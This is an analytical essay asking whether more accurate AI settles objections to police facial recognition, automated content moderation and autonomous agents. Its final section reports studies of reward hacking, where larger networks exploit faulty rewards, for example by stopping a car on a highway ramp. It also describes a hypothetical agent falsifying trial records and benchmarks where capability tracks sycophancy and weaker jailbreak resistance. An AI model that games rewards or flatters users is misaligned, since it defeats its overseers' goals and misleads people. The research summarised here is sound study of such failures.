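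These results all came from good photographs. When the leading program on mugshots had to match pictures from a kiosk camera against visa photographs, it missed one person in 30 instead of one in 500. Surveillance footage is even harder, since people look away from the camera, stand far off or wear hoods. Researchers can't say exactly how much harder, because nobody has a large collection of such images with everyone identified.

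Facial recognition has become more accurate, but the gap between demographic groups has not shrunk to the same extent. If a program is wrong about 4% of women and 2% of men, and a new version halves both rates, the gap also halves but women still have twice the error rate. NIST finds fairly small differences between groups in false negatives and much larger ones in false positives. In March 2025 the top program falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one comparison in 50, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. Across the ten best programs, the average false-positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men.

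Some of these ratios may be too high. Small groups give noisy estimates, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name counts as a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5 in practice. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he sees how the software performs outside the laboratory.

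Error rates differ much more between demographic groups in some developers' programs than in others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for programs that searched the same gallery of border photographs. One program falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a false match but explains only a little of the gap. Another program kept its false match rates within three times its rate for Eastern European women. Some companies have narrowed the gap from one version to the next, while others have let it widen. The objection about bias therefore shrinks when developers work on bias, but a buyer can't assume that a more accurate product is also fairer.

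### Looking for a few people in a crowd

Suppose 500,000 people walk past a police camera, 100 of them are wanted, and the system detects 80% of those 100. The police get 80 correct alerts. If the system also raises a false alert for one in every 6,000 of the other 499,900, they get about 83 false alerts, so slightly more than half of all alerts are wrong. Cutting the false-positive rate to one in 60,000 reduces the false alerts to about eight.

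| False-positive rate | Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | 100 | 80 | 83 | 49% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 100 | 80 | 8 | 91% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 49% |

In the last row, the police use the better system in a place where wanted people are a tenth as common, and about half the alerts are wrong again. They scan 500,000 people in every row.

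Two recent London trials were about this size. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and officers made 173 arrests, according to the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. There was one false alert, and officers quickly realised the mistake and let the person go. British Transport Police, who police the railways, started a trial at London Bridge station in February 2026, as Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* reported. They spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

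Both systems wrongly flagged about one person in half a million, far better than the improved rate in the example. The false-positive rate therefore can't explain why police made one arrest for every 2,700 people in Croydon and none on the railway. Most likely, hardly anyone on the railway police's watchlist passed through the stations, whereas the Met had picked Croydon because it was a crime hotspot where earlier operations had gone well. The railway cameras may also have missed some wanted people. The published figures can't rule that out, because nobody knows how many walked past.

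Results elsewhere vary almost as much. The Essex figures below come from *England*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, and the London figures come from City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces scanned per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
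| All Met operations, 2025 | about 4 million | 801 | about 5,000 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
| London railway stations, 2026 | over 500,000 | none | no arrests |

The objection that live cameras misidentify people is now weak in London. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 (99.5%) were correct, with roughly one false alert for every 330,000 faces. At that rate, scanning ten times as many people would produce only about 100 false alerts a year. However, these figures come from the police, and the Met did not release its full evaluation of the Croydon trial when Statewatch asked for it. The Met said its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project.

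The correct alerts raise a different issue. The system correctly identified someone on the watchlist 2,067 times, but only 962 arrests followed. Some of the people not arrested were probably complying with court restrictions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Many people will think it worth checking on sex offenders at a crowded street festival, but the stops still burdened the other 79, whom the system had matched correctly. A system that missed fewer faces would lead to more such stops.

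### The police case

The Met has used facial recognition to find people it would probably not have found otherwise, such as a woman unlawfully at large for more than 20 years and a man wanted for rape. Police elsewhere use it for purposes few people oppose. In New Delhi, for example, they used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

The Met also reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% during the trial compared with the same months a year earlier. Offences classed as violence against women and girls fell by 21%. If the cameras caused even half of these reductions, they did a lot of good, and a critic would have to explain why sparing 470,000 people a scan matters more.

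The comparison can't establish that they did, because it sets Croydon against itself a year earlier, and anything else that changed there could be responsible. Places that police choose because crime is high often improve anyway, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were also in the high street throughout every operation, and their presence may have deterred crime.

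The cameras were also in use for only about 101 hours, or just over 2% of the six months, based on 173 arrests at one every 35 minutes. They could still have reduced crime the rest of the time by taking offenders off the street, and the Met says that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon. A proper test would put cameras in a randomly chosen half of about two dozen similar town centres and send the same number of officers to all of them.

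### Errors that better software does not remove

Retrospective searches have led to much more serious mistakes, partly because they may have no minimum score for a match. A live camera reports only matches that score above a threshold, but an investigator's search may return the most similar faces, however low their scores, for a person to review. NIST considers this appropriate for police inquiries after an event. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, everyone on the list is the wrong person, however good the program is. A better program or a bigger gallery may turn up a closer lookalike, who is harder for a detective to rule out. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people may be unable to correct the software's errors, because it is often more accurate than they are and tends to fail on the hard cases.

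British police run roughly 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm they use. If the right person was in the gallery, the search returned a match more than 99% of the time, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In some circumstances, it was also more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners in England and Wales, said these were Black and Asian people. It added that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

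The 99% figure is also a poor guide to how often a search helps an investigation. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%. In most of the other searches, the person was probably not in the gallery or the image was too poor to match.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. On November 4, 2026 it described its new algorithm for retrospective searches as "highly accurate and without bias". The laboratory's narrower finding was that at some settings the Idemia algorithm's performance does not vary significantly between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test. The police can later change the settings, and a lower threshold, chosen to get more leads from blurred footage, might bring the differences back.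 Forces also can't start using the new algorithm until 2027, more than a year after the Home Office published the old one's faults. Critics and defenders can easily end up discussing different software, because the best software available and the software the police use may be years apart.

In the meantime, the main safeguard is a check of each match by a trained operator and then an investigating officer. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined this process and warned in November 2026 that a match is not proof. iGuRu.gr's *Αναγνώριση προσώπου στη Βρετανία* (2026) reports that officers do not always seem to have clear instructions about when a match justifies going to someone's home. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-matching software, says the findings concerned 291,341 searches. It advises police to look for other evidence, ask a second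 trained person and record the checks.

American cases show what can happen when officers skip these steps. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests after a false match, mostly of Black people, including Robert Williams in Detroit. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after a program matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. More recently, a white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home.

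New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Departments usually tell officers to treat a match only as a lead. But a Washington Post investigation cited in Guariglia's *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) found that officers routinely ignore this instruction and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. This may be partly because people tend to over-trust a machine that is usually right.

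Nine is a minimum, since it includes only cases that came to light. It is also small compared with the number of arrests that face recognition leads to, which was 2,878 in New York alone in the first five years. But these errors did far more damage than the false alert in Croydon, which led only to a brief conversation because officers could compare the person in front of them with the photograph. The average loss from an error, L in the formula for total harm, is therefore much higher for a retrospective search. Requiring officers to have independent evidence before making an arrest would lower L, even without better software.

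### Why use has grown

Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 5 million faces with live cameras in a year, double the number in the previous year, according to Wilding and Boffey's *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. POST puts the total for 2024 at 4.6 million. London's cameras alone scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, a rate of about 5 million a year. Statewatch lists more than a dozen forces that have used live recognition, at least four of them for the first time in the previous six months. The government announced 10 camera vans in 2025 and another 40 in January 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an £11 million investment that triples the number of vans rather than quintupling it, presumably because some forces already had their own.

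The cameras are also being used for purposes beyond the one that justified them, which is called *function creep*. Ministers promote them as a way to catch violent and sexual offenders, but in May 2026 the Met used them for the first time in policing a protest, a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Immigration officials have tried live recognition on passengers travelling from Dublin to Holyhead in Wales. Over several trials their watchlist grew from 1,942 people to 6,535, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. If the match threshold stayed the same, that would more than triple an ordinary passenger's chance of a false match.

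Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that British police can also search passport photographs with the government's permission, and that they want access to driving licence photographs. The Met is testing handheld devices that identify people in the street. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. A false match could lead the agency to detain or deport an American citizen, and its images are usually worse than those in NIST's tests.

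So accuracy and use have risen together, as Selinger and Hartzog predicted, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy helped. The Met's national lead for live recognition, Lindsey Chiswick, cited its "exceptional accuracy" when announcing that the Croydon cameras would stay. Public opinion seems to depend on accuracy too. In a survey by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, 53% of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, more than named officer training or safeguards against bias (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Statewatch opposes most police use of the technology, but accepts that complaints about bias caused by inaccuracy will become less convincing as the technology improves. At a false-positive rate of one in 6,000, the Met's 4 million scans in 2025 would have produced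 about 670 false alerts instead of about a dozen. The police could probably have coped with 670, but would have found them harder to defend, especially if most of the people stopped were Black.

The timing suggests that politics drove the wider use of facial recognition. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised wider use of the cameras after the riots of summer 2024, and the vans followed a year later. Nothing in the record indicates that a software breakthrough prompted the promise. In 2025, the police inspectorate also urged forces to make more use of retrospective searches.

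Custody-photograph searches are better evidence, because the police have used the same system since an upgrade in 2021. They ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the Police National Database alone was handling around 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. If the two figures are comparable, use rose by almost a fifth with no improvement in the software. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory tests in winter 2023 alongside work to increase searching significantly, so officials were planning the expansion before they had the results on bias.

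Poor results haven't stopped the expansion either. In 2018 the Met continued its trials after one in Stratford, east London, produced no arrests. Opponents called the software "staggeringly inaccurate", according to The Independent's *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*. By June 2026 British Transport Police had scanned 330,000 faces and received one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force then extended the trial to Underground stations, according to its announcement *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

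Falling costs probably matter too. Even the fruitless railway trial cost only about 64 pence per face. Mounting cameras on lampposts frees up vans, and staff can watch the feeds from elsewhere. The Met plans to install such cameras in the West End and Soho, and its commissioner wants more technology of this kind despite a tight budget, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). If cameras are cheaper than officers, the tight budget may be one reason to use them.

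I think accuracy mostly made the expansion easier to defend, while ministers and police chiefs decided when it would happen. If so, Selinger and Hartzog are right that accuracy removes an obstacle, but use won't necessarily grow wherever the software improves. The American cities that had banned facial recognition by 2020 did so while the error rates NIST measured were already falling fast.

The rollout of the new algorithm in 2027 could provide better evidence. If the Home Office gave it to forces in random order, researchers could compare searches per recorded crime in forces that had switched with those in forces still waiting. A rise after the switch would suggest that accuracy increases use. The vans allow a similar test of whether money increases use. If it does, a force's scans should jump when a van arrives, even if the software stays the same. Police records may already contain some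 evidence. The Home Office published the old algorithm's faults in December 2025, so if officers search less when they trust the software less, searches should have dipped in the following months.

### What the proposed British law would change

The same Home Office announcement promised a law on police use of face recognition. An independent watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Developers' products would have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias. Police could use face recognition only when it was proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning, according to the announcement, that officers believe wanted people could be in the area.

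The bias tests address an objection that is already shrinking. The proportionality rule addresses a growing one, that the police will scan more and more people who have done nothing. As the announcement describes it, the rule is weak, because wanted people could be almost anywhere in a city the size of London. The railway police could truthfully have said that wanted people might be at London Bridge station, where their cameras then found none. The rule's strength also depends heavily on who counts as wanted. According to Computer Weekly, senior officers from the Met and South Wales Police told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that they chose watchlist photographs by category of crime, without assessing the threat each person posed in that setting.

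The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says that the law should support the adoption of new surveillance technologies that make policing more effective, with safeguards. Statewatch wants most uses prohibited. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants police use banned whether or not the software is accurate.

Parliament could limit the number of people scanned without banning facial recognition. It could set a yearly cap, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose for searches, or make each force state in advance how many correct alerts it expects per 100,000 faces and stop if the results fall far short. Under such a rule, the railway police would probably have had to switch off their cameras by June 2026 instead of taking them into the Underground.

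## Content moderation: whether better classifiers settle the objections

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on a platform such as Facebook or YouTube. It is a harder test than face recognition of whether greater accuracy would resolve critics' objections, because recognising a face is a question of fact, while detecting hate speech is what Arvind Narayanan calls a matter of judgment.

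### How machines moderate

The simplest method, matching, compares each upload with files the platform has already banned. Software turns every file into a short string of characters called a *hash* and looks for that string in a database. With a basic hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different string, which makes evasion easy. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many platforms use to find child abuse images, is harder to evade. *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression* (Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2020) explains that PhotoDNA makes the picture black and white, resizes it, divides it into a grid and computes the hash from how brightness changes within each square.

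Matching can work on a large scale. In 2019 a terrorist live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the next 24 hours people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and the company blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before anyone could watch, according to Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020).

Platforms train classifiers to judge new posts. People label thousands of posts as hateful or harmless, and the software learns which patterns go with each label. It then scores new posts, and the platform picks the score at which it deletes a post or sends it to a human reviewer. Early classifiers relied heavily on single words. Soon after Google released one called Perspective, users found that it rated the word "Arabs" 63% toxic and the phrase "I love führer" 3%.

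Language models have made a third method possible. The platform gives the model a written policy and a post, and the model classifies the post as breaking the policy or not. Staff can change a rule by editing the policy, without labeling new examples. OpenAI advertised GPT-4 for this work in 2023, promising "less involvement from human moderators", as quoted in Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. Platforms now also use language models to help write policies, handle appeals and draft notices to users, according to Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression*.

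### How accurate they are

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on ordinary tweets, sampling 540,000 in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet under Twitter's own policy, and about 0.29% were hateful. None of the systems, including GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI model at the time, could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a lot of harmless speech. They performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. Many of the false alarms were tweets that were rude but attacked no protected group, and others quoted hateful words without endorsing them.

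The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, of which 2,900 are hateful, reviewers could find roughly 1,450 by reading the top 32,000. The ranking can therefore help human reviewers, but if the platform deleted all 32,000 automatically, it would also remove more than 30,000 tweets that were not hateful.

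Tonneau and colleagues think money is the real constraint on moderation. 80% of the hateful tweets they studied were still online five months after being posted. In a simulation, as many reviewers as Twitter reported having would have prevented only about a quarter of people's engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

Other errors arise because the post lacks the information needed to judge it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) examined 300 posts containing one of three slurs that the people they insult have partly reclaimed as terms of friendship or pride. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program could have matched that accuracy by always answering "reclaimed". Of the eight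 AI systems tested, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. All the systems did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

The sample is small and the models are old, and current ones may do considerably better. But when Chance and Chang tried to improve ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, by telling it that reclaimed slurs were allowed, it became more lenient towards both friendly and insulting posts. It made fewer mistakes about the friendly ones without getting better at telling the two apart. *Mod-Guide* (2026), which concerns speech about Indigenous and religious minorities, reports that multilingual models show promise on explicit hate speech but often struggle with insults that require cultural knowledge to recognise.

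A more capable model will detect more of the hints in a text. But if the same sentence is friendly from one author and abusive from another, no model can classify it from the words alone. The platform would have to give the model information about who is speaking and to whom, which Llansó and colleagues warn would reduce users' privacy. For slurs, this could mean keeping a record of users' race or sexuality. Reducing errors this way would give people a stronger reason to object to surveillance.

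### What the companies report

In 2018, Facebook said that its software had detected 38% of the hate speech it removed (Cobbe, 2020, *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms*). In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that AI did more than 95% of this work (Feerst, 2022, *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*). Both figures are shares of what Facebook removed, so they exclude the hate speech it missed. Leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. The 95% and 5% figures can both be true. If users post 1,000 hateful comments and Facebook removes 50, its software may have found 48 of those 50.

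Poor results did not reverse the trend towards automated moderation. Facebook sent its human moderators home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and First Draft's *AI won’t solve the problem of moderating audiovisual media* called the results of relying on software "not encouraging". The digital rights group EFF urged platforms at the time to treat the extra automation as temporary, but six years later it describes automation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. TikTok cut hundreds of jobs in 2024 as it shifted towards AI moderation. But in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it would rely less on automation in the United States because even a low error rate affects millions of posts.

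The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish reports on their moderation. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) collects what some of them disclosed. According to TikTok's report for the second half of 2024, automated systems review uploads before other users see them. X scans for known child abuse images, and Google scans for those as well as terrorist material and copyrighted works.

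According to Meta's own enforcement report, Facebook acted on 66.6 million pieces of content under its rules on nudity and sexual activity in the last three months of 2024. Users appealed 3.1 million of these decisions and won about 1.3 million, or 42%. Facebook restored another 92,700 posts without an appeal, so it reversed about 2% of its decisions overall. The real error rate could be well above 2%, since users left 95% of the decisions unchallenged, but it is probably well below 42%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The figures cover only mistakes under Facebook's own rules.

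### Errors and disagreements

Suppose a platform bans mockery of religion, and 100,000 of the 10 million posts its users write each day break the rule. The current classifier removes 60,000 of those posts, along with 50,000 harmless ones, so it makes 90,000 errors a day. Engineers then build a perfect classifier, which removes all 100,000 posts that break the rule and no others.

Suppose that 30% of users think people should be free to mock religion, and that they write 30% of the offending posts. The old classifier removed 18,000 posts a day by users who rejected the rule, and the perfect one removes 30,000. Greater accuracy doesn't answer their objection, because they object to the rule itself. The objection now applies to all 10 million posts, since each must pass a test that 30% of users reject before it can appear. Appeals won't help either, because a reviewer would check whether the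 post broke the rule and find that it did. The share of successful appeals would fall to zero, and the company could publish that figure as evidence that its system works well.

This doesn't mean the 30% are right. If the rule banned death threats, few people would care that some users disliked it. But we can't find out which rules are good by measuring how accurately a classifier applies them.

Perfect accuracy may not even have a clear meaning here. In the Twitter study, trained annotators agreed only moderately on tweets near the boundary between hate speech and other speech. A classifier can learn to predict how most annotators would vote on such a tweet, but the annotators in the minority have not made a factual mistake.

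### Why perfect moderation could make things worse

Gorwa and colleagues argue that even well-optimised systems can worsen three existing problems: opacity, unfairness and the hiding of political choices.

Moderation was secretive before AI, but after years of pressure Facebook had published its rules and set up an appeals process. Gorwa and colleagues feared that automation would undo this progress, since outsiders can't see why the software flagged a post, and companies keep their databases of banned files closed even to vetted researchers.

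Language models partly answer this complaint. A platform can publish the policy it gives to the model, and outsiders can test how the model applies it. In their study, Chance and Chang could change the behaviour only of systems that took their policy from the prompt. The models can also give users a fluent explanation of each decision, but it may have little to do with why the post came down. After Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models repeated the wording of those definitions whether they judged a slur friendly or insulting.

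Some of the unfairness in content moderation comes from the rules. Facebook once had a hate speech policy that was meant to treat all races equally but gave no protection to some subgroups, such as Black children. A perfect classifier would have left those subgroups unprotected in every case, whereas a human moderator might occasionally have made an exception. Better classifiers would help with unfairness that comes from errors, such as removing harmless posts by Black users more often than those by other people.

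Finally, Gorwa and colleagues worry that people will stop arguing about moderation once it runs smoothly. They point out that hardly anyone now asks what counts as spam, although somebody has to decide. Facebook boasted that it proactively removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but it reported removals only for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The percentage conceals the political question of which other groups count as terrorists.

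The prediction that better classifiers will settle objections to content moderation has so far not come true for hate speech. In late 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency rules, and Meta publicly defended its changes in the United States as protecting free expression. But hate speech classifiers still make many mistakes that people can object to. Spam filters work much better and cause less political controversy, so the prediction may yet come true for speech if classifiers become good enough.

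### Blocking a post before anyone sees it

Emma Llansó, a free expression specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues in her 2020 article *No Amount of "AI" in Content Moderation Will Solve Filtering's Prior-Restraint Problem* that a filter that judges posts before they appear imposes prior restraint, however accurate it is. *Prior restraint* means stopping people from publishing something, as opposed to holding them responsible afterwards. Governments once imposed it by licensing books.

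According to Vargas Penagos, lawyers distrust prior restraint because it delays speech, leaves the speaker to get the decision reversed, and requires someone to judge the harm before any has happened. The American Convention on Human Rights prohibits prior censorship. The European Court of Human Rights allows prior restraints but subjects them to "the most careful scrutiny".

Greater accuracy would answer more of this objection than Llansó's title suggests. A perfect filter would never delay a permitted post, so nobody would have to appeal to get one restored. But it would still have to predict harm wherever a rule depends on consequences. It would also hide what it blocked from the public, so people could not judge whether the rule was good. Laws enforced perfectly by preventing violations are hard to challenge for the same reason.

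Llansó does not treat the objection as absolute. In a working paper, she and her coauthors, including van Hoboken, say that people broadly accept screening uploads for malware, spam and child abuse images. They warn against extending the practice to other kinds of speech, and against laws that require filters.

Cobbe is more concerned with how much communication software can monitor. Human moderators mostly waited for users to report a post, and could read only a small share of what people wrote. Software can check everything, including private messages between friends, and can act without waiting for a complaint. Cobbe fears that companies will bring commercial priorities into ordinary conversation, and that people will learn to censor themselves to fit those priorities. In 2020 Cobbe acknowledged that such pervasive control did not yet exist, but thought that criticism of technical faults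 missed the main problem because engineers might fix those faults.

Cobbe's prediction has mostly come true for public posts on the largest platforms. Better accuracy there reduces the number of errors, as it did in the earlier example once cameras covered every street.

Scanning of private messages can still grow, and so can the number of rules that a platform can enforce. A matching system can block only known files, and a classifier needs newly labeled examples for each new category, but a language model can attempt any rule that someone can put into words. The Global Network Initiative counts quick updates as an advantage because moderators can respond when standards change, but they would be just as useful to a government that wants to ban a new topic.

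### Censorship and surveillance by governments

Cobbe notes that Chinese platforms already run censorship algorithms according to state priorities. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked database of about 133,000 examples that appeared to be for training a language model to do this work. It included instructions to flag sensitive material about politics, social life and the military. One text used an old idiom, "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", to comment on how power fades. A list of banned words would probably miss that, but a good language model could catch it. The database's stated purpose was "public opinion work", a term associated with state censorship and propaganda, but it did not identify who had built it. The leak is good evidence that someone was developing such a system, but it provides little evidence of how widely the system is used.

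In Europe, the dispute is about private messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to look for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. The orders could have covered encrypted services, whose operators cannot read the messages they carry. In November 2025 member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which would let companies continue to scan voluntarily. EFF warns that monitoring can become compulsory in practice if a company faces serious legal risks for not doing it.

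Better detection would resolve one serious objection to the original proposal, that police would investigate innocent people over harmless family photographs. People could still object that a company was examining everyone's private messages. A later government could also still require the same scanner to look for something else. This would be easier if the scanner could follow written instructions.

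Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials said they were looking for apparent supporters of Hamas and other designated terrorist groups. A student who supports no such group could lose a visa if the software misreads a post, and better software would make this less likely. But it would also find more students whose opinions are lawful but unwelcome to the government, and they could lose their visas even when the software reads their posts correctly.

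It is less clear how much the programme depends on AI. In a trial that summer over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics, an immigration official testified that analysts had examined more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists critics of Israel. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government's policy violated the First Amendment. So officials could target people for their opinions using a ready-made list and ordinary staff. AI would matter most for finding people who were not yet on a list.

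Moderation can also weaken protest without any order from the state. ECNL (2025), a European group that works on civic freedoms, points out that language models can suppress gatherings online and make it harder to organise marches offline. Some of this would come from errors, such as classifying a call to demonstrate as a call to violence. But a platform that banned calls to join unauthorised marches could do the same damage even if its model classified every post correctly.

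### The case for better classifiers

Defenders of automation can point out that reviewing extreme material can harm moderators psychologically, and that some come to believe the conspiracy theories they are supposed to remove. Matching helps a great deal because, once someone has identified a video, software can block copies without anyone watching them. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to a database that several companies share.

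Classifiers that rank posts for human review have a more mixed effect. In the Twitter study, about 4.5% of the tweets in the top-scoring 3.2% would be hateful, compared with 0.29% of all tweets. A reviewer working through that queue would see about 16 times as much hate per hour as one reading tweets at random. The ranking that best protects users could therefore be hard on reviewers, unless the classifiers become accurate enough to handle the clearest cases alone.

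Better software helps most with child abuse images. Almost nobody rejects the rule against them, so the disagreement in the example about religion hardly arises. Matching finds known images, and Google offers a classifier for images that no one has reported before. With a more accurate classifier, companies would find more abused children and accuse fewer innocent people. People still disagree about where companies may look, especially about whether they may search private messages.

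Better models could also weaken the objection that a few companies decide what everyone may say. Instagram lets users turn off a filter that hides bullying comments. Llansó and colleagues suggest also letting users apply moderation rules written by someone else. With a language model, people could describe in ordinary words what they would rather not see. In the earlier example, the 70% who dislike mockery of religion could hide it while the other 30% kept writing and reading it.

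Personal filters suit material that mainly bothers the reader, but not death threats or child abuse images, which harm someone even when a user hides them. They might also offer less choice than they seem to. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* warned that a handful of companies build the models that many smaller platforms use, so the decisions those companies make when building a model affect what people can say on all of those platforms. If most personal filters ran on the same two or three models, and those models mistook a friendly use of a slur for an insult, its author would disappear from the feeds of people who had asked only to avoid abuse.

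## Autonomous agents: whether more capable models misbehave less

A face matcher or a hate speech classifier gives an answer, and someone else usually decides what to do with it. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision of each step, so it can do damage by itself. For example, an agent asked to recruit patients for a hospital's drug trial might falsify records to fill the places. If agents do such things out of poor judgment, more capable ones should do them less. According to the alignment argument, however, an agent with the wrong goal will become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Researchers have tested these predictions in several ways, with mixed results.

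### Stronger agents with faulty goals

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The agents worked in four simulations: driving cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in a video game. For each simulation, the researchers defined a true reward that captured what they wanted. They then trained agents on a total of nine faulty versions of these rewards. They varied the agents' capability mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times bigger.

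In five of the nine cases, the bigger networks did worse on the true reward by exploiting a faulty one, which is called *reward hacking*. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One agent controlled a car joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to brake. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car stayed on the ramp.

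The effect of network size depended on what was wrong with the reward, as in the earlier calculation with proxy scores. Bigger networks did worse in three of the four cases where the reward measured the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commuting time, but in only one of the four where it measured the right things and weighted them wrongly. In the video game, one reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Bigger networks still scored higher, because they flew better and earned points for getting further.

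Pan and colleagues kept each faulty reward the same while they changed the network, so they can attribute the results to capability with some confidence. But their agents had learned only from one simulation, and nobody had trained them to behave well. A current language model has learned from text what commuters want, and could generate a warning that stopping cars on the ramp defeats the purpose.

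### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety tests a company could do better on just by building a more capable language model. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so a single number can summarise most of the results. They calculated this number with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. For the 26 chat models, that combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores.

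They then ranked the models by this capability score and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of +1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they have no consistent relation. A higher score on a safety test always meant a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

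| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Writing answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | +0.33 |
| Being as confident as accuracy warrants | +0.20 |
| Resisting prompts written to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
| Avoiding unethical acts in text adventure games | −0.53 |
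| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
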